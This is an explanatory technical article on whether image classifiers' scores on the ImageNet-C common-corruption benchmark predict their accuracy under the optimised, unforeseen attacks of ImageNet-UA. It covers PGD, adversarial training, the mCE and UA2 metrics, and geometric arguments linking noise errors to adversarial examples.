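# Robustness to Common Image Corruptions and Robustness to Unforeseen Attacks: How Far One Predicts the Other

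## What the two tests measure

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns a label such as "beagle" or "school bus" to a picture. Its developers usually report its accuracy on test pictures of the same kind as those it learned from. Cameras in the field produce worse pictures, which may be out of focus, noisy, heavily compressed or taken in fog. People may also alter a picture on purpose to make the classifier mislabel it. A classifier is robust to the extent that it stays accurate on such pictures.

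Researchers test for accidental and deliberate damage separately, though often with similar distortions. A corruption benchmark applies snow, blur or compression artefacts by the same fixed recipe for every classifier and averages the errors. An adversarial test searches for the particular pattern of snow or artefacts that makes a given classifier fail. The standard corruption benchmark is ImageNet-C, from 2019. ImageNet-UA, from the same year and rebuilt in 2023, tests classifiers with unforeseen attacks, which are attacks that the classifier's developers did not know of or train against. Both start from ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories.

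Software can add snow to a photograph of a dog by scattering white flakes over it and setting the brightness of each flake at random. A person still sees a dog, and a good classifier usually still outputs the right label. The software can also adjust the brightness of each flake, a little at a time, in whichever direction makes the classifier's output worse. A person still sees a dog in the snow. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019; rewritten 2023) tested both kinds of snow on ResNet-50, a 2015 network that serves as the usual baseline. On a sample of 1,000 images, ResNet-50 was right 75.2% of the time without snow and 74.8% with random snow. With snow tuned against it, its accuracy in the paper's main evaluation was 0.1%. Human raters, choosing from a list of labels, correctly labeled 90.0% of the tuned snow images and 95.4% of the clean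 ones.

Much of the damage is specific to the model under attack. When the same researchers tuned snow to fool ResNet-50 and tested a newer network, ConvNeXt-V2-tiny, on the resulting images, it still classified 65.2% correctly, down from 81.4% under random snow.

### Perturbations, attacks and adversarial training

Clean accuracy is the share of undistorted test images that a model labels correctly. For ResNet-50 on ImageNet it is about 76%.

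A computer stores a colour image as a list of numbers, three for each pixel. An Lp perturbation changes these numbers within a limit on the Lp norm of the change. The L-infinity norm is the largest single change, so a limit of 4/255 means that no colour value moves by more than 4 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The L2 norm is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, so an attacker can change a few pixels a lot or many pixels slightly. Most research on adversarial robustness uses one of these two norms because limits on them are easy to state and enforce.

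The standard way to find a harmful perturbation is projected gradient descent, or PGD, which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the centre of their method. It relies on the loss, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. For an L-infinity limit, each step has the form

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big)$$

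Here *x* is the original image, *y* its label, θ the model's weights and *S* the set of allowed changes. The attacker computes the gradient, which shows how the loss responds to each colour value, and moves every value a small distance α in the direction that raises the loss. If the resulting image is not allowed, the projection Π replaces it with the nearest allowed image. The attacker repeats this process, typically for dozens of steps.

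PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of five images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack using gradients alone would do much better. The conjecture does not hold for every model. DINOv2, a large network from Meta that learned from unlabelled images, had 15.3% accuracy under the PGD attack that Kaufmann and colleagues ran at 4/255, but 0.0% under AutoAttack, a set of stronger attacks. Any measured "worst-case" accuracy is therefore an upper bound on the true figure.

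Adversarial training uses the attack as a teaching tool. At each training step the developer attacks the current batch of images, using the model as it stands at that moment, and then updates the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images. Formally this is a minimisation wrapped around a maximisation:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big]$$

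Adversarial training greatly improves accuracy under attack but also causes a large drop in clean accuracy. In the 2023 measurements, a ResNet-50 with ordinary training had 0.0% accuracy under L-infinity PGD at 4/255, while one trained against L-infinity attacks of up to 8/255 had 38.9%. The adversarially trained model's clean accuracy was 54.5%, compared with 76.1% for the ordinary one. A low value of the training objective implies protection only against changes inside *S*. Snow, warping and coloured polygons lie outside any small Lp limit, so whether the protection extends to them has to be measured.

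### ImageNet-C and the mean corruption error

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, built ImageNet-C by applying 15 common corruptions to the ImageNet validation images, which are photographs that models do not train on. The corruptions fall into four groups:

| Group | Corruptions |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
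| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic warping, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption comes at five severities, from barely visible to nearly destructive, so every photograph yields 75 corrupted copies. Where possible, the details vary between photographs; each fog cloud, for instance, is unique. The copies are fixed, downloadable files, so every model is tested on the same ones. The rules discourage training on the 15 corruptions, and Hendrycks and Dietterich supplied four extra ones (speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation) for tuning. CIFAR-10-C applies the same idea to the tiny images of CIFAR-10.

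The score is the mean corruption error, or mCE, and lower is better. For each corruption, the tester adds up the model's error rates at the five severities, $e_1$ to $e_5$, and divides by the sum of $a_1$ to $a_5$, the matching error rates of AlexNet, a network from 2012:

$$\mathrm{CE} = \frac{e_1+e_2+e_3+e_4+e_5}{a_1+a_2+a_3+a_4+a_5}$$

As an invented example, suppose AlexNet's error rates on snow are 70, 80, 85, 90 and 95%, which sum to 420, and a newer model's are 40, 55, 65, 75 and 80%, which sum to 315. The newer model's corruption error on snow is 315/420, or 75%. The mCE is the plain average of the 15 corruption errors. ResNet-50's real corruption errors run from 57% on brightness to 89% on frosted glass blur, and its mCE is 76.7%.

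An mCE of 76.7 means that, averaged over the corruptions, the model makes about three quarters as many errors as AlexNet, not that it is wrong 76.7% of the time. Scores can exceed 100, and SqueezeNet, a very small network, has 104.4. Dividing by AlexNet's errors keeps the hardest corruptions from dominating the average. It also makes each point of error count for more on corruptions that AlexNet handled fairly well.

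A model can lower its mCE simply by being more accurate in general, since an image it gets wrong when clean will usually stay wrong under fog. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts the clean error first to measure only the decline that the corruptions cause. On that measure ResNet-50 scored 105.0, slightly worse than AlexNet's 100, so most of its improvement over AlexNet was in ordinary accuracy. Adversarial scores have the same problem, because an image the model already gets wrong counts as a success for the attacker.

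Scores have since fallen a long way. *DINOv3* (2025), the paper on the successor to DINOv2, reports an mCE of 19.6. Comparing this with 76.7 somewhat overstates the improvement, because the newer model was tested on larger images than the 2019 networks. ImageNet-C tested generalisation to unfamiliar distortions as long as models trained on clean, curated photographs. But for *LAION-C* (2025), Li, Klein and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a huge collection of images from the web, and easily found pictures with the same sorts of noise, blur, weather and digital artefacts. Models that train on such data have probably met the test distortions already, and their scores on ImageNet-C have begun to level off. For these models, the mCE measures a mixture of generalisation and familiarity in proportions that are hard to determine.

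### Averages and worst cases

Hendrycks and Dietterich set out the difference between the two kinds of robustness in a pair of formulas. Corruption robustness is

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[\Pr\big(f(c(x))=y\big)\big]$$

In words: draw a corruption *c* from a collection *C*, find the probability that the model labels a corrupted image correctly, and average over the corruptions. Adversarial robustness, in the form they quote, is

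$$\min_{\|\delta\|_p<b}\ \Pr\big(f(x+\delta)=y\big)$$

where *b* is a small budget for the perturbation δ. In both formulas the probability Pr runs over images *x* with their correct labels *y*. The average has become a minimum, and the distortion now depends on the model.

In principle, the average should weight each corruption by how often it occurs in the world. ImageNet-C weights its 15 corruptions equally, so its average reflects its designers' choice of corruptions rather than the conditions any particular camera meets. The formula for the minimum, read literally, picks one perturbation for all images. In practice, attackers tailor a perturbation to each image, which is a harder test. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (2022) gives the usual image-by-image version, in which the loss is one if any allowed perturbation causes a mistake and zero otherwise.

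If a model correctly classifies a dog photograph under 999 of 1,000 possible snow patterns, its average-case accuracy on that photograph is 99.9%, but its worst-case accuracy is zero because an attacker will use the one pattern that fools the model. *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness* (2023) defines average-case robustness as the probability that a model's answer stays the same under random noise, and adversarial robustness depends only on whether that probability is less than one. An adversarial test therefore gives the same result for a photograph that fails under one pattern in a thousand and a photograph that fails under nine hundred. A corruption benchmark easily separates those two, but it can barely distinguish one failure in a thousand from none.

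### ImageNet-UA and UA2

ImageNet-UA carries the worst-case idea beyond Lp perturbations. Kaufmann and colleagues define unforeseen robustness as

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D},\,A\sim\mathcal{A}}\Big[\min_{x'\in S_x^A}\mathbf{1}\{f(x')=y\}\Big]$$

In the formula, $S_x^A$ is the set of all versions of an image *x* that an attack *A* can produce within its size limit. The indicator **1** equals one when the model labels a version correctly and zero otherwise, so the minimum is zero if any version causes an error. The expectation averages this minimum over images and a population of attacks. The attacker has full access to the model, including its gradients, and the defender may not train on any of the test attacks.

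The 2023 benchmark uses eight attacks. JPEG alters the compressed form of the image, Elastic warps it, Wood overlays a pattern of rings, Glitch shifts colours within horizontal bars, Kaleidoscope adds coloured polygons, Pixel coarsens it block by block, Snow adds flakes, and Gabor covers it with textured noise. For each attack, PGD tunes the settings of the distortion instead of the raw pixels. In a comparison of search methods, random search with 1,000 model queries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while the gradient-based search lowered it to 7.2%.

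The summary score, UA2, is the mean of the model's accuracies under the eight attacks, and higher is better:

$$\mathrm{UA2} = \frac{1}{8}\sum_{A} \mathrm{Acc}(A, \varepsilon_A, f)$$

where $\varepsilon_A$ is the size limit for attack *A*. There are three sets of limits, and the headline score uses the medium one. For an ordinary ResNet-50 the eight accuracies are 0.0 (JPEG), 4.4 (Elastic), 6.3 (Wood), 0.4 (Glitch), 0.0 (Kaleidoscope), 0.3 (Pixel), 0.1 (Snow) and 0.9 (Gabor), which average to a UA2 of 1.6. The best model in the 2023 evaluation, a DINOv2, reached 27.7. People did far better on the same kinds of image: raters were right on 91.2% of the attacked pictures on average, though only on 80.2% of those under Glitch.

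The 2019 edition used a different score, mUAR, based on 100 ImageNet categories and six attacks (L1, Elastic, JPEG, Fog, Snow and Gabor). It divided a model's accuracy against each attack by the accuracy that adversarial training against that attack could achieve, then averaged the results. An ordinary ResNet-50 scores 13.2 on mUAR and 1.6 on UA2, so the two scales are not comparable.

UA2 is an average of worst-case accuracies. An image counts as correct under an attack only if the model withstands the strongest version of that attack the search could find. UA2 then averages accuracy over the eight attacks, so a good result on one can make up for a bad result on another. A ConvNeXt-base network with L-infinity adversarial training has a UA2 of 22.3, the mean of accuracies that range from 47.9% under Wood to 2.5% under Kaleidoscope. If an attacker could choose among the eight attacks, that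 model's accuracy would be at most 2.5%.

The two tests also differ in how much computation they need. ImageNet-C takes 75 passes through the model per photograph. At the medium limits, the eight attacks take 740 optimisation steps per photograph, each with a forward and a backward pass, and they require access to the model's internals. A developer who could infer UA2 from mCE would avoid most of that work.

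An early sign that the two kinds of robustness are somehow connected came in 2019, when Hendrycks and Dietterich tested Adversarial Logit Pairing, a defence against L-infinity attacks that other researchers had already broken. On a small-image version of ImageNet, the defence still made a ResNet-50 change its prediction 41% less often under mild everyday perturbations. This connection raises three questions. Do models with a low mCE also tend to have a high UA2? Do the methods used to improve robustness, chiefly adversarial training, data augmentation and pretraining on very large datasets, improve both scores? Can the corruption score, which takes less compute, replace the adversarial one when someone has to decide whether to trust a model?

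## The distortions that appear in both tests

ImageNet-C and the UA2 average share four kinds of distortion: JPEG compression, elastic warping, pixelation and snow. ImageNet-C also contains fog and blur. ImageNet-UA has attacks with those names too, but they are among eleven extra attacks that do not count towards UA2. Kaufmann and colleagues released the extra attacks so that developers could tune a defence without using the eight test attacks.

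| ImageNet-C corruption | Attack of the same kind in ImageNet-UA | Part of UA2? |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | JPEG | yes |
| Elastic warping | Elastic | yes |
| Pixelation | Pixel | yes |
| Snow | Snow | yes |
| Fog | Fog | no, extra attack |
| Defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom blur | Blur | no, extra attack |
| Gaussian, shot and impulse noise | none | |
| Frost, brightness, contrast | none | |
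| none | Wood, Glitch, Kaleidoscope, Gabor | yes |

The four shared distortions make up 4 of the 15 corruptions in the mCE and half of the attacks in UA2. The overlap was larger in 2019, when Elastic, JPEG, Fog and Snow were four of the six attacks in mUAR.

Some distortions without a match in the table still have a close relative in the other test. ImageNet-C brightens a picture by raising one channel of the hue-saturation-value colour space, and an extra attack called HSV tunes colours in the same space. The optimised attack closest to pixel noise is the ordinary Lp attack, which can change every pixel independently. Kaufmann and colleagues report accuracy under an L-infinity attack next to UA2 but leave it out of the average.

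The four attacks without a counterpart are further from anything a camera produces. Wood computes rings from the sine of each pixel's distance to the centre and multiplies them into the picture, and the attacker bends the rings. Glitch turns the picture grey before it shifts the colours. No ImageNet-C image looks like either of these, or like Kaleidoscope's polygons or Gabor's textured noise, so mCE can give only indirect evidence about half of UA2.

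### How each test makes snow

Hendrycks and Dietterich generate snow with a short program, and the machine-learning library YAMLE includes an adapted copy of it. The program makes a sheet of grey static by drawing a random number for every pixel. It enlarges the middle of the sheet so the specks grow into flakes, erases every value below a cut-off, and blurs the rest along a random angle so the flakes seem to fall. Then it whitens the photograph by blending in a brightened grey copy. Finally, it adds the flakes twice, the second time with the sheet rotated by 180 degrees.

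The severity level sets the constants in this recipe. From severity 1 to severity 5, the share of the original picture kept by the whitening step falls from 80% to 55%, and the smear grows longer. None of these steps uses the classifier.

An attacker who wants to tune snow has to know how each setting affects the model's loss. The cut-off gets in the way, because a small change to an erased value changes nothing in the picture. Kaufmann and colleagues therefore rebuilt snow from scratch. All their attacks share one form:

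$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = A(x, \delta), \qquad \|\delta\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

Here *A* is a differentiable function that distorts the image *x*, and δ is the list of settings, called latent variables, that PGD tunes.

For Snow, the software starts with a grid that is zero almost everywhere, with non-zero numbers, δ, at scattered random places. It passes a small filter over the grid to turn each of those numbers into a snowflake whose intensity depends on the number. Because the filter is differentiable, PGD can use the gradient to adjust each flake separately, brightening one while dimming its neighbour. At the main setting, PGD updates the flakes 100 times per photograph.

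The size limit caps the L2 norm of the flake intensities at 10 on the low setting, 15 on medium and 25 on high. Suppose a picture has 900 flakes. On the medium setting, an attacker could give every flake an intensity of 0.5, or give 225 of them an intensity of 1 and the rest 0. ImageNet-C has no such limit, and each of its five severity levels is a set of constants.

PGD changes the intensities of the flakes but not their positions, so it finds the most harmful intensities it can for one random arrangement. An attacker who tried several arrangements on each photograph would do at least as well. Kaufmann and colleagues repeated the evaluation with five random seeds, and the UA2 of an ordinary ResNet-50 had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points. This stability is little evidence of how much an attacker would gain by picking the best arrangement for each photograph. The score is an average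 over thousands of photographs, which hides how much the result for each one depends on its arrangement.

In the 2019 edition of the benchmark, Kang, Sun and colleagues compared optimised snow with heavy random snow. The optimised flakes were fainter but did more harm, so how much a snowfall hides an object from a person is a poor guide to how much it affects a model.

### How each test makes JPEG artefacts

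YAMLE's program for ImageNet-C saves the photograph as a low-quality JPEG and opens it again. The quality settings for the five severities are 25, 18, 15, 10 and 7 out of 100. The process has no random element, so each photograph has exactly one compressed version at each severity, and no worse version can be drawn.

An attacker therefore needs to adjust something other than the quality setting. The JPEG format divides a picture into small patches, describes each patch as a sum of wave patterns (the discrete cosine transform), and rounds the strength of each wave to make the file smaller. The rounding loses detail. It also blocks the gradient, because a slightly different strength usually rounds to the same number. Kaufmann and colleagues got around this with a technique that Richard Shin and Dawn Song published in 2017.

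The JPEG attack changes the strengths of the waves that encode an image, then converts the result back to pixels. It runs PGD for 80 steps under an L-infinity limit in the compressed space, so at the medium setting no strength changes by more than 3/255. The resulting picture contains many small wave patterns chosen to mislead one model, rather than the effects of heavier compression, so a model that copes well with JPEG compression at quality 7 has had no exposure to them.

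### Why a shared name does not mean shared images

The other shared distortions differ in similar ways. ImageNet-C pixelates a photograph by shrinking the whole image, to 60% of its width at severity 1 and 25% at severity 5, and enlarging it again. The Pixel attacker chooses how strongly to coarsen each block, so one part of the picture can stay sharp while another loses its detail. ImageNet-C's elastic corruption randomly tilts or stretches the whole picture and also shifts its pixels in a smooth, random pattern. The elastic attacker only shifts pixels, and it chooses the smooth pattern rather than drawing it at random.

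The two tests also blur images differently. ImageNet-C's motion blur smears the whole picture at one random angle, while the Blur attack mixes the picture with a single blurred copy of itself, and the attacker tunes the mixture from pixel to pixel. Fog is the closest match. Both versions use the diamond-square algorithm, a standard method for generating cloud-like textures, and they differ mainly in whether its parameters are random or chosen by the attacker.

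Hendrycks and Dietterich saved all ImageNet-C images as lightly compressed JPEGs, so a picture with ImageNet-C snow also has slight compression artefacts.

The distortions also differ in strength. Kaufmann and colleagues measured accuracy under unoptimised versions of their attacks, which keep their random starting settings. Unoptimised Snow barely affects ResNet-50, which gets about 25% of images wrong with or without it. ImageNet-C's snow does much more damage. ResNet-50's corruption error on it is 78%, which means it makes 78% as many errors as AlexNet. AlexNet gets 43.5% of clean images wrong and is very unlikely to do better on snowy ones, so ResNet-50 must get at least 0.78 × 43.5, or about 34%, of the snowy images wrong.

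For JPEG compression and pixelation, the same calculation gives an error rate of at least 33% on ImageNet-C, compared with about 26% under each unoptimised attack. For elastic warping it gives 37%, the same as under the unoptimised attack, so it doesn't show whether the two error rates differ.

Neither score sets a limit on the other, because the Snow attacker and ImageNet-C draw on different sets of images, and the attacker's are gentler on average. If the attacker could choose any of the snowfalls that ImageNet-C might have drawn, accuracy under attack could never exceed the model's average accuracy over them, and a poor ImageNet-C result would guarantee a poor result under attack.

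Even Snow differs between the two editions of ImageNet-UA. The code that Kang, Sun and colleagues published for the 2019 edition lists six sizes per attack, which for Snow run from 0.0625 to 8, whereas the 2023 limits are 10, 15 and 25. They calibrated the 2019 sizes so that the best accuracy adversarial training could reach would fall roughly as it does under L-infinity attacks of increasing size. The calibration was loose at the largest size, where the best adversarially trained ResNet-50 still had 41.2% accuracy under Snow but only 1.1% under JPEG.

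### What optimisation adds

The effect of tuning is easiest to see in ResNet-50's results on each attack. The last column of the table gives the share of attacked pictures that human raters labelled correctly.

| Attack | ResNet-50, random settings (%) | ResNet-50, optimised settings (%) | People, optimised settings (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow | 74.8 | 0.1 | 90.0 |
| JPEG | 74.3 | 0.0 | 93.4 |
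| Pixel | 74.1 | 0.3 | 92.6 |
| Elastic | 62.8 | 4.4 | 92.0 |
| Glitch | 55.8 | 0.4 | 80.2 |
| Wood | 55.7 | 6.3 | 91.4 |
| Gabor | 47.7 | 0.9 | 93.4 |
| Kaleidoscope | 6.3 | 0.0 | 93.0 |
| Average | 56.4 | 1.6 | 91.2 |

Snow, JPEG and Pixel, which appear in both ImageNet-C and UA2, show the difference between random and optimised distortions most clearly. Their random versions lower ResNet-50's accuracy by about one point or less, while their optimised versions reduce it to zero. Random versions of Elastic, Glitch, Wood and Gabor lower accuracy moderately, and optimising them removes most of the accuracy that remains.

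Newer networks lose less accuracy to the random, unoptimised versions of the attacks. The accuracy of ViT-small, a vision transformer, fell from 78.5% on clean images to 69.2% on average under these versions, and that of ConvNeXt-V2-tiny fell from 82.1% to 74.7%. In this respect the unoptimised attacks behave like ordinary corruptions, and Kaufmann and colleagues found that networks with higher accuracy under them tend to have a lower mCE.

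Kaleidoscope's random polygons cut ResNet-50's accuracy to 6.3% even without optimisation, so optimisation can account for at most 6.3 points of the loss. For this network, the Kaleidoscope term in UA2 therefore mostly reflects an average-case weakness, which ImageNet-C has no images to reveal. The weakness varies widely between models. Under the same random polygons, ConvNeXt-V2-tiny kept 60.7% accuracy and ViT-small 47.7%, while a Swin-small transformer with L-infinity adversarial training kept only 10.2%. Without Kaleidoscope, ResNet-50's average accuracy under random settings would be 63.6% instead of 56.4%.

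The random-settings column comes from an experiment on 1,000 images, in which optimised attacks left ResNet-50 with an average accuracy of 13.2%. The main evaluation left it with 1.6%, so the smaller experiment probably used weaker attacks. A separate comparison by Kaufmann and colleagues gives ResNet-50 55.2% under random settings and the same 1.6% under optimised attacks. Optimisation therefore lowers accuracy by about 43 points in the first comparison and 54 in the second, a very large drop in both.

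In the 1,000-image experiment, pictures that Kaufmann and colleagues had tuned against ResNet-50 left ViT-small with 60.0% accuracy, compared with 69.2% for random settings, and ConvNeXt-V2-tiny with 67.7%, compared with 74.7%. Tuning therefore lowered accuracy by 7 to 9 points on these two networks, compared with 43 points on ResNet-50 itself. Tuning makes the pictures somewhat harder in general, but it mostly exploits the weaknesses of the network it targets.

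Images tuned against the adversarially trained Swin-small transferred better than those tuned against an ordinary network, at least to ResNet-50. ResNet-50's accuracy was 37.0% on the Swin-tuned images, compared with 56.4% on images distorted at random settings. An attacker without access to the target model would therefore do better to tune images against a robust network.

### Random search and gradient search

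A model can do well on random snow and fail completely on optimised snow. Suppose that, for every photograph, a model fails on 1% of possible snow patterns. A corruption benchmark that draws one pattern at random for each of 10,000 photographs finds about 100 errors, so the model scores 99%. An attacker who can search all the patterns finds one that causes an error for every photograph, so the model scores 0%.

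Now suppose another model fails on all snow patterns for 100 of the photographs and on none for the other 9,900. It also scores 99% on the benchmark and still scores 99% under attack. Both models have the same corruption score, so that score can't be used to tell them apart.

An attacker could break the model that fails on 1% of patterns by trying random patterns, without using gradients. The chance of missing every harmful pattern in 1,000 random tries is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. Real models are much harder to break this way. In Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison of search methods, 1,000 random queries per image left average accuracy at 74.1%, while gradient-based search reduced it to 7.2%.

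They do not name the model in that comparison. It cannot be the ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet, because a single random draw reduces that model's accuracy to 56.4%, and the worst of 1,000 draws must do at least as much damage as a typical one. The comparison was probably on CIFAR-10, because the figure of 7.2% is close to the 7.4% they report on the CIFAR-10 version of the benchmark for an ordinarily trained network with 95.8% clean accuracy. If so, the gradient search did far more damage in 20 to 80 steps per attack, each with a forward and a backward pass, than 1,000 random tries did.

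The two figures also suggest that harmful settings are rare. In at least 67 of every 100 combinations of image and attack, the gradient search found a harmful setting and the random search did not. If 0.3% of the possible settings for one of these combinations were harmful, 1,000 independent draws would miss them all only about one time in twenty. The harmful share is therefore likely to be below 0.3% for most combinations.

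ImageNet-C has one picture per corruption and severity for each photograph, so failures this rare almost never show up in it. Yet nearly every image has such a failure close to it, and why this happens depends on the geometry of the model's errors.

### Whether people can still read the attacked pictures

UA2 counts a model as wrong whenever its answer differs from the original label. That is fair only if the distorted picture still shows the original object, and an attacker allowed large distortions could cover the object completely. Kaufmann and colleagues checked this with paid raters, who saw pictures from 200 ImageNet categories and either picked a label from a short list or marked the picture as too corrupted. Four raters judged each picture, and the majority decided the result.

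The eight rates in the table average 90.8%, not the published 91.2%, but the difference is too small to matter. Raters were right at least 90% of the time on seven of the eight attacks, compared with 95.4% on clean pictures. This is reasonable evidence that the attacks don't change the correct label and that ResNet-50's 1.6% accuracy is a failure of the model.

Glitch is the exception, with 80.2% correct and 16.0% of pictures marked as corrupted or ambiguous. If about one Glitch picture in six is hard for people to read, some of the errors models make on Glitch should not count as errors. An accuracy of around 80% may be close to the best anyone should expect.

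The raters marked 4.2% of the clean pictures as corrupted or ambiguous but only 0.6% of those under the JPEG attack, so the marks must contain a few points of noise. Differences between attacks smaller than that probably mean little.

The human and model percentages also come from tasks of different difficulty. A sample question from the study offers people four labels (Granny Smith, pretzel, pufferfish and saxophone), while a classifier has to choose among 1,000 categories, many of them dog breeds. The study shows that people can still tell what kind of thing is in a distorted picture, but not that they could name a dog's breed, with or without snow.

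## Why average-case and worst-case errors are linked, and how loosely

Random snow rarely makes a ResNet-50 fail, but a guided search finds a snow pattern that does for almost every photograph. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (2019), Ford, Gilmer and colleagues argued that such a gap is normal for a classifier that makes occasional mistakes on noisy pictures. They considered Gaussian noise, which adds a separate random number from a bell curve to every colour value. Part of the argument is a theorem that holds for every classifier, and the rest depends on the shape of the set of images that real networks misclassify.

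### When the boundary is flat

A picture can be treated as a point in a space with one coordinate per colour value. A 224 by 224 colour image, the usual size for ImageNet models, has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 coordinates, each between 0 and 1. The points that a classifier labels wrongly form its error set, *E*. A corruption benchmark estimates how often randomly distorted copies of a photograph land in *E*, while an attacker looks for the point of *E* nearest to the photograph. Ford and colleagues assume that noise never changes the correct label.

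In the simplest case, the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat, and *E* is everything on its far side. Linear classifiers have boundaries like this. Let *d* be the distance from the photograph to the boundary, and σ the standard deviation of the noise. Movement parallel to the boundary never causes an error, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so that part is a single bell-curve number with standard deviation σ. The model makes a mistake when this number exceeds *d*, which happens with probability

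$$\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$$

Here Φ(*t*) is the probability that a standard bell-curve number falls below *t*. Solving for the distance gives

$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

An error rate of 1% corresponds to 2.33 standard deviations, so with σ = 0.1 the boundary is 0.23 away.

The noise moves the picture farther as the number of colour values, *n*, grows, although *n* does not appear in this formula. A typical noise pattern has length σ√*n*. That is 0.17 for three colour values, which is less than the distance to the boundary, 5.5 for a CIFAR-10 image with 3,072 values, and 38.8 for the ImageNet-sized picture. Noise that causes a mistake once in a hundred tries therefore moves the ImageNet-sized picture about 167 times as far as an attacker has to. Spread evenly over that picture, the attacker's change is about 0.15 of one step per colour value on the usual scale from 0 to 255.

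Reducing the error rate pushes the boundary away very slowly:

| Error rate in noise with σ = 0.1 | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 10% | 0.13 |
| 1% | 0.23 |
| 0.1% | 0.31 |
| 1 in a million | 0.48 |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 0.79 |
| about 5 × 10⁻¹⁹⁸ | 3.0 |

Even a distance of 3 would not make a model safe. Ford and colleagues show example pictures in which changes shorter than 5 are almost invisible, and an L-infinity attack at 4/255 can change an image by a length of up to 6.1. Heavier noise gives a stricter test, but still not a strict enough one. At σ = 0.6, which buries much of a picture's detail, the error rate would have to be below 10⁻¹⁵ for the boundary to be 5 away.

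### When the boundary is curved

The boundaries of neural networks are not flat, so Ford and colleagues measured how well the formula fits them. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the model was wrong 1% of the time and compared it with the distance to the nearest error PGD could find. In several CIFAR-10 and ImageNet models, the two were related nearly as they would be for a flat boundary on most images. The fit was worst for an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model, where the nearest errors found were somewhat further away than the formula gives.

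For example, an ImageNet model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies of a panda photograph "miniature poodle" at σ = 0.08. The formula gives a distance of 0.246 to the nearest poodle error, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack that accepted any wrong label found an error at 0.024, which the model labelled "indri", a kind of lemur. The rate of one kind of mistake in noise poorly predicts how close other kinds are.

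The theorem in the argument, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, requires no assumption about the model. Take a photograph and all its noisy copies, and suppose that a share μ of the copies, less than half, lands in *E*. Let ε* be the median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error. Then

$$\varepsilon^* \le -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

with equality when the boundary is flat. The right-hand side is the flat-boundary distance again, and any other shape of error set with the same probability leaves the typical noisy copy at least as close to an error. With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, at least half of the noisy copies are within 0.23 of a mistake, and a fuller version of the theorem puts at least 99.6% of them within 0.5.

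The theorem limits the distance to the nearest error from a typical noisy copy, not from the clean photograph. Suppose a model labels every picture within 38.96 of the photograph correctly and every picture beyond that wrongly. Nearly all noise patterns at σ = 0.1 have lengths close to 38.8, and about 1% exceed 38.96. A typical noisy copy is then only 0.16 from an error, as the theorem requires, while the clean photograph is 38.96 from the nearest one. Noise errors therefore prove that noisy copies have errors close by. For clean photographs, the evidence is the measured flatness of real boundaries, which is strong but not a proof.

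MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, is an exception. The adversarially trained MNIST model of Mądry and colleagues withstands small L-infinity changes, but it classified only 78.2% of digits correctly under noise with σ = 0.3, compared with 96.9% for an ordinary model. The adversarially trained model appears to round each grey value towards black or white, which cancels small changes but makes its decision boundary far from flat.

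### What a low error rate in noise guarantees

The theorem sets an upper limit on the distance to the nearest error, but no lower limit. The error set could include a thin, needle-shaped region that ends right beside the photograph. Random noise would almost never land in that region, but an attacker following the gradient might go straight to it. A model with a low error rate in noise can therefore still have errors arbitrarily close to the photograph.

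Even if the boundary is known to be flat, testing with noise can establish only a small minimum distance to it. If a model correctly classifies 10,000 noisy copies of one photograph, its true error rate on such copies is probably below 3 in 10,000. At σ = 0.1, that puts the boundary at least 0.34 away from the photograph. A million copies without an error would raise this minimum to 0.45. ImageNet-C has only five copies of each photograph with Gaussian noise.

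Training on noise leaves many of these rare errors in place. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model on noise and tested it at σ = 0.1. About 40% of the test images still had an error rate of at least one in a thousand, and the flat-boundary formula implies that each of those images has an error within a distance of 0.31.

An attack can also miss errors that exist nearby. In Kaufmann and colleagues' comparison, random search missed most of the errors that gradient search found. *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning* (Huang, 2026) formalizes the difference between an error existing and an attack finding it. It assigns each image the smallest perturbation that carries it to the decision boundary, and it describes how the share of vulnerable images grows as the allowed perturbation increases. A separate part of the theory covers the path a given procedure takes and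 whether it reaches the boundary. The theory provides no formula for calculating worst-case accuracy from a corruption score.

### Random directions and the square root of the dimension

Ford's account builds on *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016), which compares the length of the shortest perturbation that causes an error with the length needed in a random direction. In *n* dimensions, only about 1/√*n* of a random perturbation's length points towards any given flat boundary, so it must be about √*n* times as long as the shortest harmful one to cause an error. For an ImageNet-sized picture, √*n* is 388.

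This is consistent with the factor of 167 above, because the larger number describes noise that often causes errors and the smaller one describes noise that causes them 1% of the time. *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations* had already reported the effect for linear classifiers in 2015. For 2,500 dimensions and a 1% error rate, the paper gives a factor of at least 15, and the flat-boundary formula gives 21.

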